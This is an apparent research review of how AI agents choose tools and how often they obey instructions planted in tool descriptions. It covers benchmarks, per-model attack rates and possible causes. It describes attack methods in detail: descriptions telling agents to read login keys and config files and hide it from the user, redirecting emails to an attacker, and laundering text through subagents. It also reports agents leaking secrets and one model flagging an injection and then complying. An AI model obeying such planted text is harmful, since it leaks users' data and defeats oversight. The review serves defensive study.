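| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |

Rewriting the listings in neutral language removed most of the advantage from crude praise. Grok 3 Mini's selection rate for the promoted tool fell from 89.4% to 22.7%, close to chance. Tailored listings lost less, and GPT-OSS-20B still chose them 63.3% of the time. Listings tailored with the rewriting in place recovered at least part of the loss in every model, and all of it in Llama and Qwen. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law again, because the people writing the listings adapt to the new measure.

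Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from the tools' names, which the rewriting did not change and which Sneh and colleagues found to have a strong influence. A more basic limit of rewriting is that a model can delete a plainly promotional word like "best" but cannot tell whether a neutral-sounding claim about speed or coverage is true.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a measure secret from those who might game it. Secrecy doesn't look promising for tools, because tool authors can often test their wording on the same models that their customers use. Even tailored listings written with no knowledge of users' requests or competing tools won around 60% of selections, compared with around 80% with full knowledge.

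Sneh and colleagues judged the remedy by how evenly it spread selections across tools that could do the job, treating an even spread as the ideal. That is a reasonable test of fairness between equivalent tools, but it would be a poor aim where quality differs. In the ten-tool example, an agent that spread its choices evenly would average 0, the same as when a random manipulator always wins. A good remedy should bring the average back towards 1.09, or above it if the remedy adds new information. The Oxford tests recorded which tool the agent picked, not how well the user's request turned out, so they can't show whether neutral rewriting does this.

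### Where the comparison breaks down

Goodhart's law describes the choice between tools well. The agent cannot observe its goal, so it uses a measure instead, and tool authors who profit from the measure can easily raise it. The law fits less well in one respect, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that people had observed before it collapsed. Most descriptions do match the code, so their accuracy is a regularity that could collapse. It is much less clear that polished or confident wording was ever a sign of a better tool. In Hasan and colleagues' sample, for example, companies' descriptions were not significantly better than independent developers'. If models select tools for wording that never tracked quality, they have been using a bad measure from the start rather than a good one that decayed.

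Planted instructions work differently. An agent that opens a private file because of an instruction in the clock tool's description is following that instruction, not misjudging which tool is best.

An agent that follows the planted instruction is obeying a source that has no authority over it, not maximising a corrupted measure. If the agent knew the true quality of every tool, it would always choose the best one, and the selection problem would disappear. But the planted instruction would still be in its context window, and the agent might still obey it. The instruction would also be a danger if the clock were the only tool on the list and there were nothing to select.

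Goodhart's law could cover this only on a very broad reading, in which text in a tool list was perhaps once reliably safe to follow and attackers exploited that regularity until it collapsed. That reading would also cover a burglar who finds a key under the doormat. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to "adversarial" as a category for this reason. The broad reading also suggests the wrong remedy, because a more accurate estimate of the clock's quality would not protect the file.

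A rival description is that agents trust testimony too much, believing things because someone has said so. On this view, a tool description is the word of an interested party, and the agent goes wrong by accepting it without considering who wrote it, what the writer stood to gain and whether the writer was entitled to speak on the subject. This description covers more of the failures than Goodhart's law does. It applies to false descriptions, to an author's praise of her own tool, and to planted instructions that pose as requirements of the tool, since a model that believes the requirement is real has a reason to take the extra step it calls for.

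But testimony also leaves some results unexplained, such as the preference for the first tool on a list and the fall from 1.54 to 1.09, which happens even if every author is honest and merely imprecise. A bare command is not testimony, because it offers nothing to believe. To explain why an agent obeys one, trust has to include authority as well as belief.

The most effective sentence in the Maryland experiment combined a claim about the tool's quality with an instruction to use the tool whenever possible. With GPT-4.1, the claim alone multiplied use by 4.4 and the instruction alone by 3.0, so even an experiment about choosing tools may have measured some obedience. Attributing the same praise to the tool's author in some cases and to an independent reviewer in others would help separate the explanations. An agent that weighs testimony should trust the author's praise less, while one that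 merely responds to flattering words would treat both alike.

Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of how tools have performed in the past, which a trusted third party or a decentralised system would compile from other agents' experience. This record would measure quality better than documentation does and come from a more independent source, but tool authors would then have a reason to fake good results.

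## How often do models obey instructions planted in documentation?

Published success rates for tool poisoning attacks range from 0.4% to 99.7%, depending on the model and the test. The rate is the share of valid test runs in which the agent followed the planted instructions, but researchers disagree about what counts as following them. Some count a written request to call a tool, while others look for a changed file or a stolen secret. The lowest rates come from several 2026 models, in a test that used attacks based on published techniques.

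### The demonstration of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a popular coding agent. In one, the researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read some private files first, pass their contents in an extra argument and not mention this to the user. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a key for logging in to other computers and a configuration file that often holds passwords for other services, and sent both to the server.

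Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog hid most of what the agent was about to send. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the notice, also described the experiment on his own site. In that version, the planted instruction is to send the public half of the login key, which is not a secret. Leaking the configuration file would be serious in either version.

In the other experiment, Cursor was connected to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with an addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the user to add any numbers, and the change appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

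These experiments showed that the attack could work, but Invariant Labs did not report how many attempts it took or how other agents behaved. The company also had a commercial interest, since the notice recommends its own security software.

### Planted rules on real servers

Wang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China and Beihang University released the first large test, MCPTox, in August 2025. It has 1,348 test cases built on 45 working public servers with 353 tools. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases from a few examples, and the researchers checked by hand that the server's legitimate tools could carry out each planted action.

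The poisoned descriptions followed three patterns, and their success rates differed a good deal.

| What the poisoned description does | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a step to the service the user asked for | The user asks for the time and the agent reads a private key | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check with a rule about other tools | The user asks for a new file and the agent reads a private key first | 26.7% |
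| Changes one argument of a call the user wanted | The user's email goes to the attacker's address | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to notice because the call itself still matches the request. Opening a private key while creating a file is an extra step, but an agent that sends an email to the wrong address is still taking the step the user requested.

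The test covered 16 models in 20 settings, because four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 each ran both with and without reasoning before the answer. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning.

Models hardly ever refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually done what the user asked and ignored the planted instruction. In another 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues scored as a failure because the attack was supposed to work through legitimate tools. They still regard such calls as a sign of manipulation. That seems right for a bogus background check, but an agent that calls a poisoned clock tool when the user asks for the time may only be following the user's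 request.

Models did not obey every planted instruction, however. Wang and colleagues took malicious commands from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions given to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. With reasoning on, the commands worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox descriptions. With reasoning off, the rates were 0% and 14.0%.

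The researchers' explanation is that the old commands specified only what to do, while an MCPTox description also specifies when to do it and gives a reason, such as a security check. If a command doesn't specify when to act, the model has no reason to follow it at any particular moment. This is plausible, but the experiment removed the timing and the reason together and used only one small model, so it can't show which of the two matters more.

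More forceful wording made planted instructions only slightly more successful on average. Putting a tag that marked the text as important before the instruction raised the average success rate by 2.0 percentage points, and telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions raised it by 2.6. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the tag reduced the success rate for changing an argument from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because it made the text look suspicious.

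The main weakness of MCPTox is that it looks only at the call the model writes, not at whether the call would have run or done any damage. A real client with a confirmation step might have stopped some of the attacks Wang and colleagues counted. Their case counts are also inconsistent, since the figures for the three patterns add up to 1,497 rather than 1,348.

### Looking for effects in a sandbox

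*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents followed planted instructions by checking what happened on the computer. Its benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 cases covering six kinds of harm, including running commands, leaking sensitive information and misusing files. Before each run, the researchers reset an isolated environment containing dummy files, loaded the tools, and gave the agent an ordinary request, such as summarising a document. Scripts then collected changed files and server logs, and a person confirmed whether the planted instruction had taken effect. The researchers ran each case five times on each of eight models, for 160 runs per model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

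| Model | Attack succeeded | User's request completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 98.0% |

The right-hand column shows that these agents nearly always finished the user's task as well. A user whose task fails may look into why, but most of these users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

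Part of the gap between these rates and those of MCPTox probably comes from differences in the test cases. In MCP-TDP the poisoned tool could be the one the user needed, so the planted step looked like a condition of using it. Some of the planted steps were also mild, such as a weather tool's requirement that the agent list the files on the desktop to keep the tool's data current. A model might do that and still refuse to send a password to a stranger, but Liu and colleagues do not break down their results by how alarming the instruction was.

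Liu and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the planted instructions. When the attacker added a new tool to the agent's list, the attack succeeded 82.8% of the time on average. When the attacker altered the description of an existing tool, such as a file reader, it succeeded 95.2% of the time. They attribute the higher rate to a bias like human trust, in which agents examine familiar tools less closely.

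The evidence does not fully support that reading. The researchers worded the instructions differently, disguising those in existing tools as routine maintenance and presenting those in new tools as mandatory requirements. The environment was also reset before every case, so the agent had no experience of the "familiar" tool and could recognise a file reader only as a common kind of tool. Testing for misplaced trust would require planting the same sentence in both existing and new tools.

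The decimals in these results are also less reliable than they look. One failure in 160 runs gives a success rate of 99.4%, but several rates in the comparison of new and altered tools are 99.7% or 99.8%, so they can't be simple shares of the runs. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them. The broad finding that these models usually complied doesn't depend on the decimals.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested a common defence by adding filters based on LlamaGuard, Meta's model for screening unsafe text, to two of the agents. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini. The researchers conclude that such filters can be counterproductive, but a rise of 1.8 points is only about three runs in 160, so the safer conclusion for Gemini is that the filter made no difference. The researchers suggest that the filter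 screens for obvious malice and misses the planted step because it resembles an ordinary requirement of the tool.

Liu and colleagues found that some agents, mainly DeepSeek and Claude models, tried to repair the damage after carrying out a planted instruction. The agent noticed that the result (a deleted file, for example) had nothing to do with what the user wanted, and made a new plan to undo it without being asked. The paper does not say how often these repairs happened or worked. The benchmark still counts these runs as successful attacks, which is reasonable because an agent may be able to restore a file but can't take back a password it has already sent.

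### Eighteen models in July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli, at the software company Dynatrace, ran the largest test with recent models from 22 to 24 July 2026 and are due to present it at a security workshop in November. They combined 18 models, 12 frameworks and 45 attack scenarios, which gives 9,720 combinations. (One of the 12 "frameworks" was OpenAI's plain programming interface, as a baseline.)

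In each run, the agent connected to a legitimate server, which could read, write and list files and send web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned text. The user's request was harmless. The researchers planted a file containing a fake secret in the agent's workspace and set up a web server to act as the attacker's and record every request it received. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, if the agent read the planted file, or if the attacker's web server received a request. They did not count calls that the model wrote but the framework never sent.

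Some combinations produced no usable result. The researchers skipped 268, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5, and 237 ended in errors. They left both groups out of the denominator, so that with V for vulnerable runs and R for resistant ones

```
attack success rate = V / (V + R) = 2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 22.9%
```

Counting every error as resistance would lower the figure to 22.4%, and counting every error as a successful attack would raise it to 24.9%, so excluding errors makes little difference overall. It makes more difference for Claude Fable 5. A content filter at the provider caused many of that model's errors by blocking the exchange before the model produced anything. Its rate is 0.4% without those runs and would be 13.5% if they counted as successful attacks, which seems unreasonable because the filter blocked them.

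The 2,113 successes do not all show the same degree of harm.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a qualifying call, but nothing reached the attacker's web server | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's web server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% |

Verified theft occurred in 255 of 9,215 valid runs, or 2.8%. This is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often a real attack would steal something. In 1,067 of the runs in the top row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself. The researchers had built those tools to record the call and return a dummy reply without contacting the web, but a real attacker who owned the server would have received whatever the agent put in the call. In another 290 runs in that row, the agent only read the planted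 file, which is a weaker success for the attacker because nothing left the computer.

The success rate also varied with the kind of attack. Attacks targeted descriptions in 26 of the 45 scenarios and succeeded 27.2% of the time in those scenarios, slightly above the overall rate. When the description switched to Chinese or German and called the planted step a compliance requirement, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 valid runs.

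The differences between models were much larger.

| Model | Successes | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
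| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, about 42% of its valid runs, citing the poisoned description. No model in MCPTox refused even 3% of the time. In most of its other runs, Opus 4.8 didn't follow the instructions in the description. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, explicitly refused in only 17 runs. The three most vulnerable models complied without any sign that they had recognised an attack.

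In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. Four runs out of 527 are too few to call this behaviour typical, but they show that a monitor shouldn't treat a model's warning as proof that the model declined to make the call.

The results look stable. Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand. When they repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 points and 93.5% of combinations got the same verdict. The model rates are slightly too low, though, because one framework rejected some malicious tools for having duplicate names before the model saw them, and those runs count as resistant.

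A more important gap is that the researchers did not measure how well each agent worked without poisoned documentation. An agent that rarely calls a tool will look safe on this test. That may explain the surprising results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. For each of these models, the attack's success rate was exactly the same in all nine frameworks with similar overall results, while the typical model's rate varied by about ten points. If the two models seldom called tools in most frameworks, their low rates are weak evidence of good judgement.

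### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that more capable models are often easier to attack because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Liu and colleagues call the same idea the "Paradox of Capability". A strong model reads every detail of a tool's description and plans around it, including any instruction an attacker planted, while a weak model may miss the instruction or fail to carry it out.

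The best evidence on how reasoning affects whether models obey planted instructions comes from the Qwen3 models, because reasoning can be switched on and off in the same model. In MCPTox, switching it on raised the attack success rate at every model size.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
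| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

The columns give much less support to the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was the least vulnerable of the four, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. The pattern is no clearer across model families. They list Phi-4, which had an attack success rate of 70.2%, among the more powerful models, but it is a small model from Microsoft. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably among the strongest models they tested, and its rate of 34.3% was below average.

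The sandbox results have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the leading model for reasoning, although GPT-4o, unlike DeepSeek-R1, was not designed for reasoning. Their main example of a weaker model "failing safely" is Qwen3-32B, which followed planted instructions to run commands only 15% of the time. But it followed instructions involving code injection, sensitive information and misuse of files at least 96% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed those involving misuse of files 64% of the time. Qwen3's lower average comes mainly from two of the six categories, so it is hard to attribute to a general inability to follow instructions.

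The 2026 results contradict the claim as a general rule. Among Anthropic's models, the newer and stronger ones resisted better. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all had rates below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. But Mistral Large 3 was more vulnerable than both the older Mistral Large 2 and the much smaller Ministral.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude from their results that the effort each company puts into alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) predicts resistance to planted instructions better than the model's size or age does. But in their discussion they warn that models may become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions, since MCP doesn't mark which instructions are legitimate.

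The two positions fit together if success requires the agent both to be able to carry out the planted instruction and to be willing to:

```
P(attack succeeds) = P(agent can carry it out) × P(agent goes along, given that it can)
```

More capable models are better at carrying out planted instructions. In 2025 almost no model refused, so the chance that a model would try to follow such an instruction was often high, and differences in ability could show up in the results. Training a model to reject planted instructions lowers that chance, and can lower it enough to outweigh any gain in ability. On this account, capability is dangerous when a model gets better at following instructions without getting better at judging where they come from. This is only an interpretation that fits the results, because none of these studies measured the two factors separately.

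The fall from 72.8% or 99.7% to 0.4% does not measure progress, because the tests differ too much. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested tool poisoning on four OpenAI models in email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. They counted an attack as successful only when a log of the agent's calls linked the poisoned text to an actual violation, such as a confidential email going to the attacker. The average success rate was 22.6% over 860 runs. The same model can therefore score very differently from one test to the next.

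| Model | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hao and Tan | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 90.0% | | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 89.3% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% | 84.8% | | |
| GPT-4o | | 99.7% | 25.1% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | | 25.0% | |

GPT-4o's rate of obeying planted instructions differs fourfold between laboratories because they used different tasks, instructions and definitions of success. DeepSeek-R1's rates vary so widely between studies that the 3.6% may reflect trouble calling tools, as its identical rates across frameworks suggest.

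Comparisons within one test are safer. In July 2026, the same scenarios worked half the time on Amazon Nova Pro and almost never on Claude Fable 5, a gap that differences in scoring can't explain. But all 45 scenarios drew on published techniques, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may have seen similar attacks in training, which would partly explain a low success rate. They also cite MCP-ITP, a system from early 2026 that generates poisoned descriptions automatically and reached a success rate of 84.2%. Nobody in these studies tried such a system on the most resistant models.

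### What the developers' own tests cover

AI companies publish a system card with each major model. This report on the model's abilities and risks usually includes tests of prompt injection. The results that have drawn attention in 2026 mostly concern web pages, emails and other content that an agent reads while it works, and they do not include separate rates for poisoned tool descriptions.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks, which OpenAI defines as those arriving in material that a tool supplies to the model, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, covering known attacks on connectors, which link the model to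 outside services. A poisoned tool description reaches the model before it calls any tool, so good results against attacks in returned content may not carry over to descriptions. Some evidence that placement can matter a great deal comes from the InjecAgent commands that failed when researchers moved them into descriptions.

Anthropic's tests cover more situations. One of its cards lists an outside benchmark for tool use, a live programme that pays people to find successful attacks, and tests of coding and computer use. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic rates both as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. It also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. These results agree with the low rates all three Claude models had in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on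 the later Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The results for Opus 4.8 show that a low success rate can depend heavily on the attack. Only 1.5% of the attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli tried on the model succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own browser tests, attackers hijacked an agent running on the same model 31.5% of the time with its safeguards off and 0.5% of the time with them on.

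## Why do models treat documentation as authoritative?

Many models act on documentation by default, and there are five plausible reasons. Models need documentation to use tools at all, their training gives them little practice at doubting it, it appears close to the operator's instructions, many of its ordinary sentences are commands, and models usually have nothing to compare it with. This behavior is not inevitable, since some 2026 models almost never follow poisoned descriptions.

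Any of these could lead a model to believe a tool description's claims, follow its instructions, or both. For example, an agent might believe a false claim that a tool keeps no records but refuse an instruction in the same description to send someone a password.

### Models need documentation to use unfamiliar tools

Developers used to teach a model a new tool by showing it demonstrations, a few worked examples of correct calls. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh et al., 2023) compared this with giving the model the manual instead. On existing tests, models with only the documentation did about as well as models with demonstrations. On a new test with hundreds of tools, models with only documentation did clearly better than those with only demonstrations. Models given the manuals of several image and video programs could also combine the programs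 to reproduce what two newly released systems did.

The researchers controlled what each model received, so this is causal evidence that documentation makes models better at using tools. Developers therefore have a good reason to want models that follow documentation written by strangers.

If models trust documentation because it is useful, a planted instruction should work best when it looks like a requirement for using the tool. The MCPTox results fit this. Planted instructions that included a reason and specified when to act worked far more often than bare commands.

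A calculator's description can change where an agent sends the user's email. The usefulness of documentation doesn't explain this, because following such an instruction doesn't help the agent use the calculator or the email tool. A model can also rely on a description without accepting all of it. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a Claude model noticed that a description asked it to collect a login key, reasoned that this was unrelated to the task, and refused to use the tool.

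### Training gives little reward for doubt

When developers train a model to use tools, they typically give it a request and some documentation, then reward it for calls that lead to a correct answer or train it to imitate such calls. If the documentation is always accurate, the model never sees a case in training where following it is wrong.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a share q of the descriptions in training is false, and that a task scores 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if a false description leads it astray. Checking a description always reveals the truth, but uses up extra steps worth c. The average scores are then

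```
always trust:  1 − q
always check:  1 − c
```

Checking raises the score only if q is greater than c. If q is zero, any checking lowers the score, so training will tend to remove the habit.

The known flaws in the documentation in public tool-use datasets are mostly omissions. The 2023 ToolLLM project used ToolBench, an early example of these datasets, to train models to use thousands of real online services. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that ToolBench takes its documentation from the marketplace RapidAPI, where many entries lack a description of what the tool does or the types of its parameters. A model trained on such entries may learn to guess missing information, but it gets no practice at rejecting false claims unless some entries are also wrong.

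Gorilla, another 2023 project, added retrieved documentation to the user's request and trained the model to use it as a reference. The project presented the model's ability to adapt when the documentation changed as an advantage. This helps when a developer updates a service, but it would also make the model follow a malicious update.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a training method in which a model both builds tools and uses them. In tool-use tasks, the model receives up to three tool definitions, of which one suits the question and the others come from unrelated categories. It never sees the code. It has up to five turns to call tools and answer, while the training software runs the real functions and returns their results. From the unrelated tools, the model learns to judge whether a description is relevant, not whether it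 is honest. Because a model writes the tools, a definition could still be misleading by accident, but this would probably push the model more toward writing clear definitions than toward distrusting bad ones.

Researchers showed little interest in this question until recently. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026), which examines documentation across 14 tool-use datasets, observes that most earlier work treats documentation as a fixed input. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists misleading documentation as a cause of wrong tool calls and notes that developers typically train agents on fairly static data.

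This evidence is only suggestive. AI companies rarely publish the data they use to train their leading models, so false descriptions may be more common there than in the public datasets. To test for a causal effect, researchers could train two copies of a model on data that differ only in how many descriptions are false. In the closest study, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained several models on examples that included false search results. At best, the models became slightly more resistant to false results, and some became less resistant. That counts against the idea that a few false examples would be enough to make models resistant, but the training was small in scale and covered false tool results rather than false tool descriptions.

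### Descriptions sit where models expect instructions

Special markers in the context window show whether each part comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these role labels gain authority. Developers deliberately train models to put system and user instructions ahead of conflicting text from tools. The paper also argues, without measuring the effect, that the rest of the training data unintentionally teaches models to obey system text, because it consists largely of conversations in which the model nearly always does what that text asks.

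A role label shows where the software put a piece of text, which may not be where the text came from. He and colleagues demonstrated this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. They gave it a repository containing an attacker's request to start a server with an obvious backdoor. When the agent read the request in a file, it inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused.

In another version, the attacker's text told the agent to delegate the job. The agent passed it to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The software presented the job to the subagent as a message from the user, and the subagent started the server. In a repeat of the attack, an automatic reviewer checked risky actions. It rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although no user had approved anything.

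The attack worked on six coding agents, with an average success rate of 97.3% once the text had reached the user level. This is good evidence that mislabelled text can inherit authority. The Codex comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect, however, because the subagent also started with a fresh context and apparently ran the server without first inspecting it, which the main agent had done.

Tool descriptions may gain authority in the same way, although He and colleagues' attacks used other routes. In MCPTox, for example, Wang and colleagues put the poisoned tool in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), alongside the legitimate tools. That position doesn't indicate that an outsider wrote the text. OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool outputs no authority by default, but a model receives tool descriptions before any tool has returned anything.

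If models treat text as more authoritative because of where it appears, they should obey a planted instruction more often when it is in a tool's description than when it is in the tool's result. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The request, the tools and the planted text stayed identical, and only the text's location changed. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for four of the models and for all 13 together.

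| Model | Text in the tool's result | Same text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

The position of the text clearly matters, but the direction of its effect depends on the model. GPT-5.4 never followed the text in a tool's result but followed it in a description more than a quarter of the time. Perhaps OpenAI trained this model to distrust what tools return, and that distrust did not extend to descriptions. GPT-4.1 followed the text more often in results than in descriptions, which is hard to explain if descriptions get their authority from the system prompt. Across the 6,830 attempts, position alone accounted for almost none of the variation in success, while the combination of model and position accounted for much more.

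The comparison is flawed because a model always sees a tool's description but sees its result only after calling the tool. Some models may have avoided the attack in results by not calling the tool. That could explain part of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but it would make GPT-4.1's gap look smaller than it is.

Models may give more weight to recent text, which would weaken the authority of documentation they read earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that commands planted in tool results work because they are the newest text the model has read, whereas a tool description is one of many it read earlier. Several experiments support such an effect. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that planted text succeeded more often in the later fields of a tool's response. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on GPT-4o in tool-use tasks, text at the end of a document or message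 worked 51.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% for the same text at the start.

The benefit of coming last does not seem to extend to the order of steps in a whole task. *ToolHazard* found that attacks were more effective when the agent encountered them at an early step, while Guo and colleagues found that the order in which an agent read its sources made little difference. Sakib and colleagues' results may be mixed because models differ in how much weight they give to recent text and to privileged text. They did not test the same text in the operator's own instructions, which would show how much authority a description has compared with those instructions.

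### A rule of use looks like a command

Role markers show where a tool's description begins and ends, but not which of its sentences are facts, advice or orders. Legitimate advice and planted instructions can have the same grammar, so the model has to distinguish them by content, and it may rely on whether a sentence looks like it belongs in documentation.

Guo and colleagues have the best evidence for this. They gave coding agents long tasks and planted the same instruction in different files. The agents read all these files through tools, so the role label never changed. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted text. On average, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. When the instruction would have introduced a common database vulnerability, the model followed it 79% of the time in the README,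 59% in the to-do file, 28% in a data file and 11% in a code file.

The average depends heavily on two of the seven malicious goals in the test. Instructions for three others almost never worked in any file, and for one goal the code file was the most effective place. The researchers also began every task by asking the agent to look over the project, including any documentation, to understand the context. That request may have given the README some of the user's authority. The experiment shows that the kind of file affects how often the agent obeys, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from the text's appearance.

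Phrasing planted text as a command does not ensure that a model will follow it. When Guo and colleagues' attacks failed in the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4 ignored the planted text in 66.8% of cases and explicitly refused in the other 33.2%. GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3% of failed attacks and refused in 0.7%. But Sakib and colleagues did not adapt their planted text to tool descriptions, and it still succeeded in them 31.5% of the time on average. The failure of bare commands in MCPTox may therefore be specific to the one small model or to the commands in that test.

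Shaikh and Montaruli found that an attack's success does not always depend on claims of official authority. Text that posed as an authoritative part of the protocol succeeded in only 3.3% of valid runs, while an attack on how agents fill in a call's arguments, which documentation normally explains, succeeded in 51.9%. However, each figure seems to come from a single scenario, and compliance language was very effective in another, so the contrast is only suggestive.

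The format of the whole description may also matter. The framework smolagents presents each tool to the model as Python code, with the description as a comment. Attacks succeeded there 34.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% to 26.1% in the nine frameworks whose rates were close to one another. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that models have learned to be cautious with structured tool definitions but not with code. That could be true, but smolagents also does less checking of the calls models write, and the test did not vary format and checking separately.

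### The model has nothing to compare the description with

An agent that has never used a tool knows only what the author wrote about it. Believing the author may then be the best available policy. Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that roughly 87% of descriptions match the code. Suppose that relying on a correct description gains the user g, that relying on a wrong one costs her l, and that doing without the tool gains nothing. Relying on the description is worthwhile when

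```
0.87 × g  >  0.13 × l,    or    l  <  6.7 × g
```

For a weather forecast, the harm from an error is probably less than seven times the benefit of a correct answer. For a tool that handles passwords, the harm could be thousands of times greater. An agent can therefore justify some trust without evidence, but a sensible agent would demand more evidence as the possible damage rises. Persistent errors can also cancel a tool's benefit. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given consistently misleading results could do worse than agents given none.

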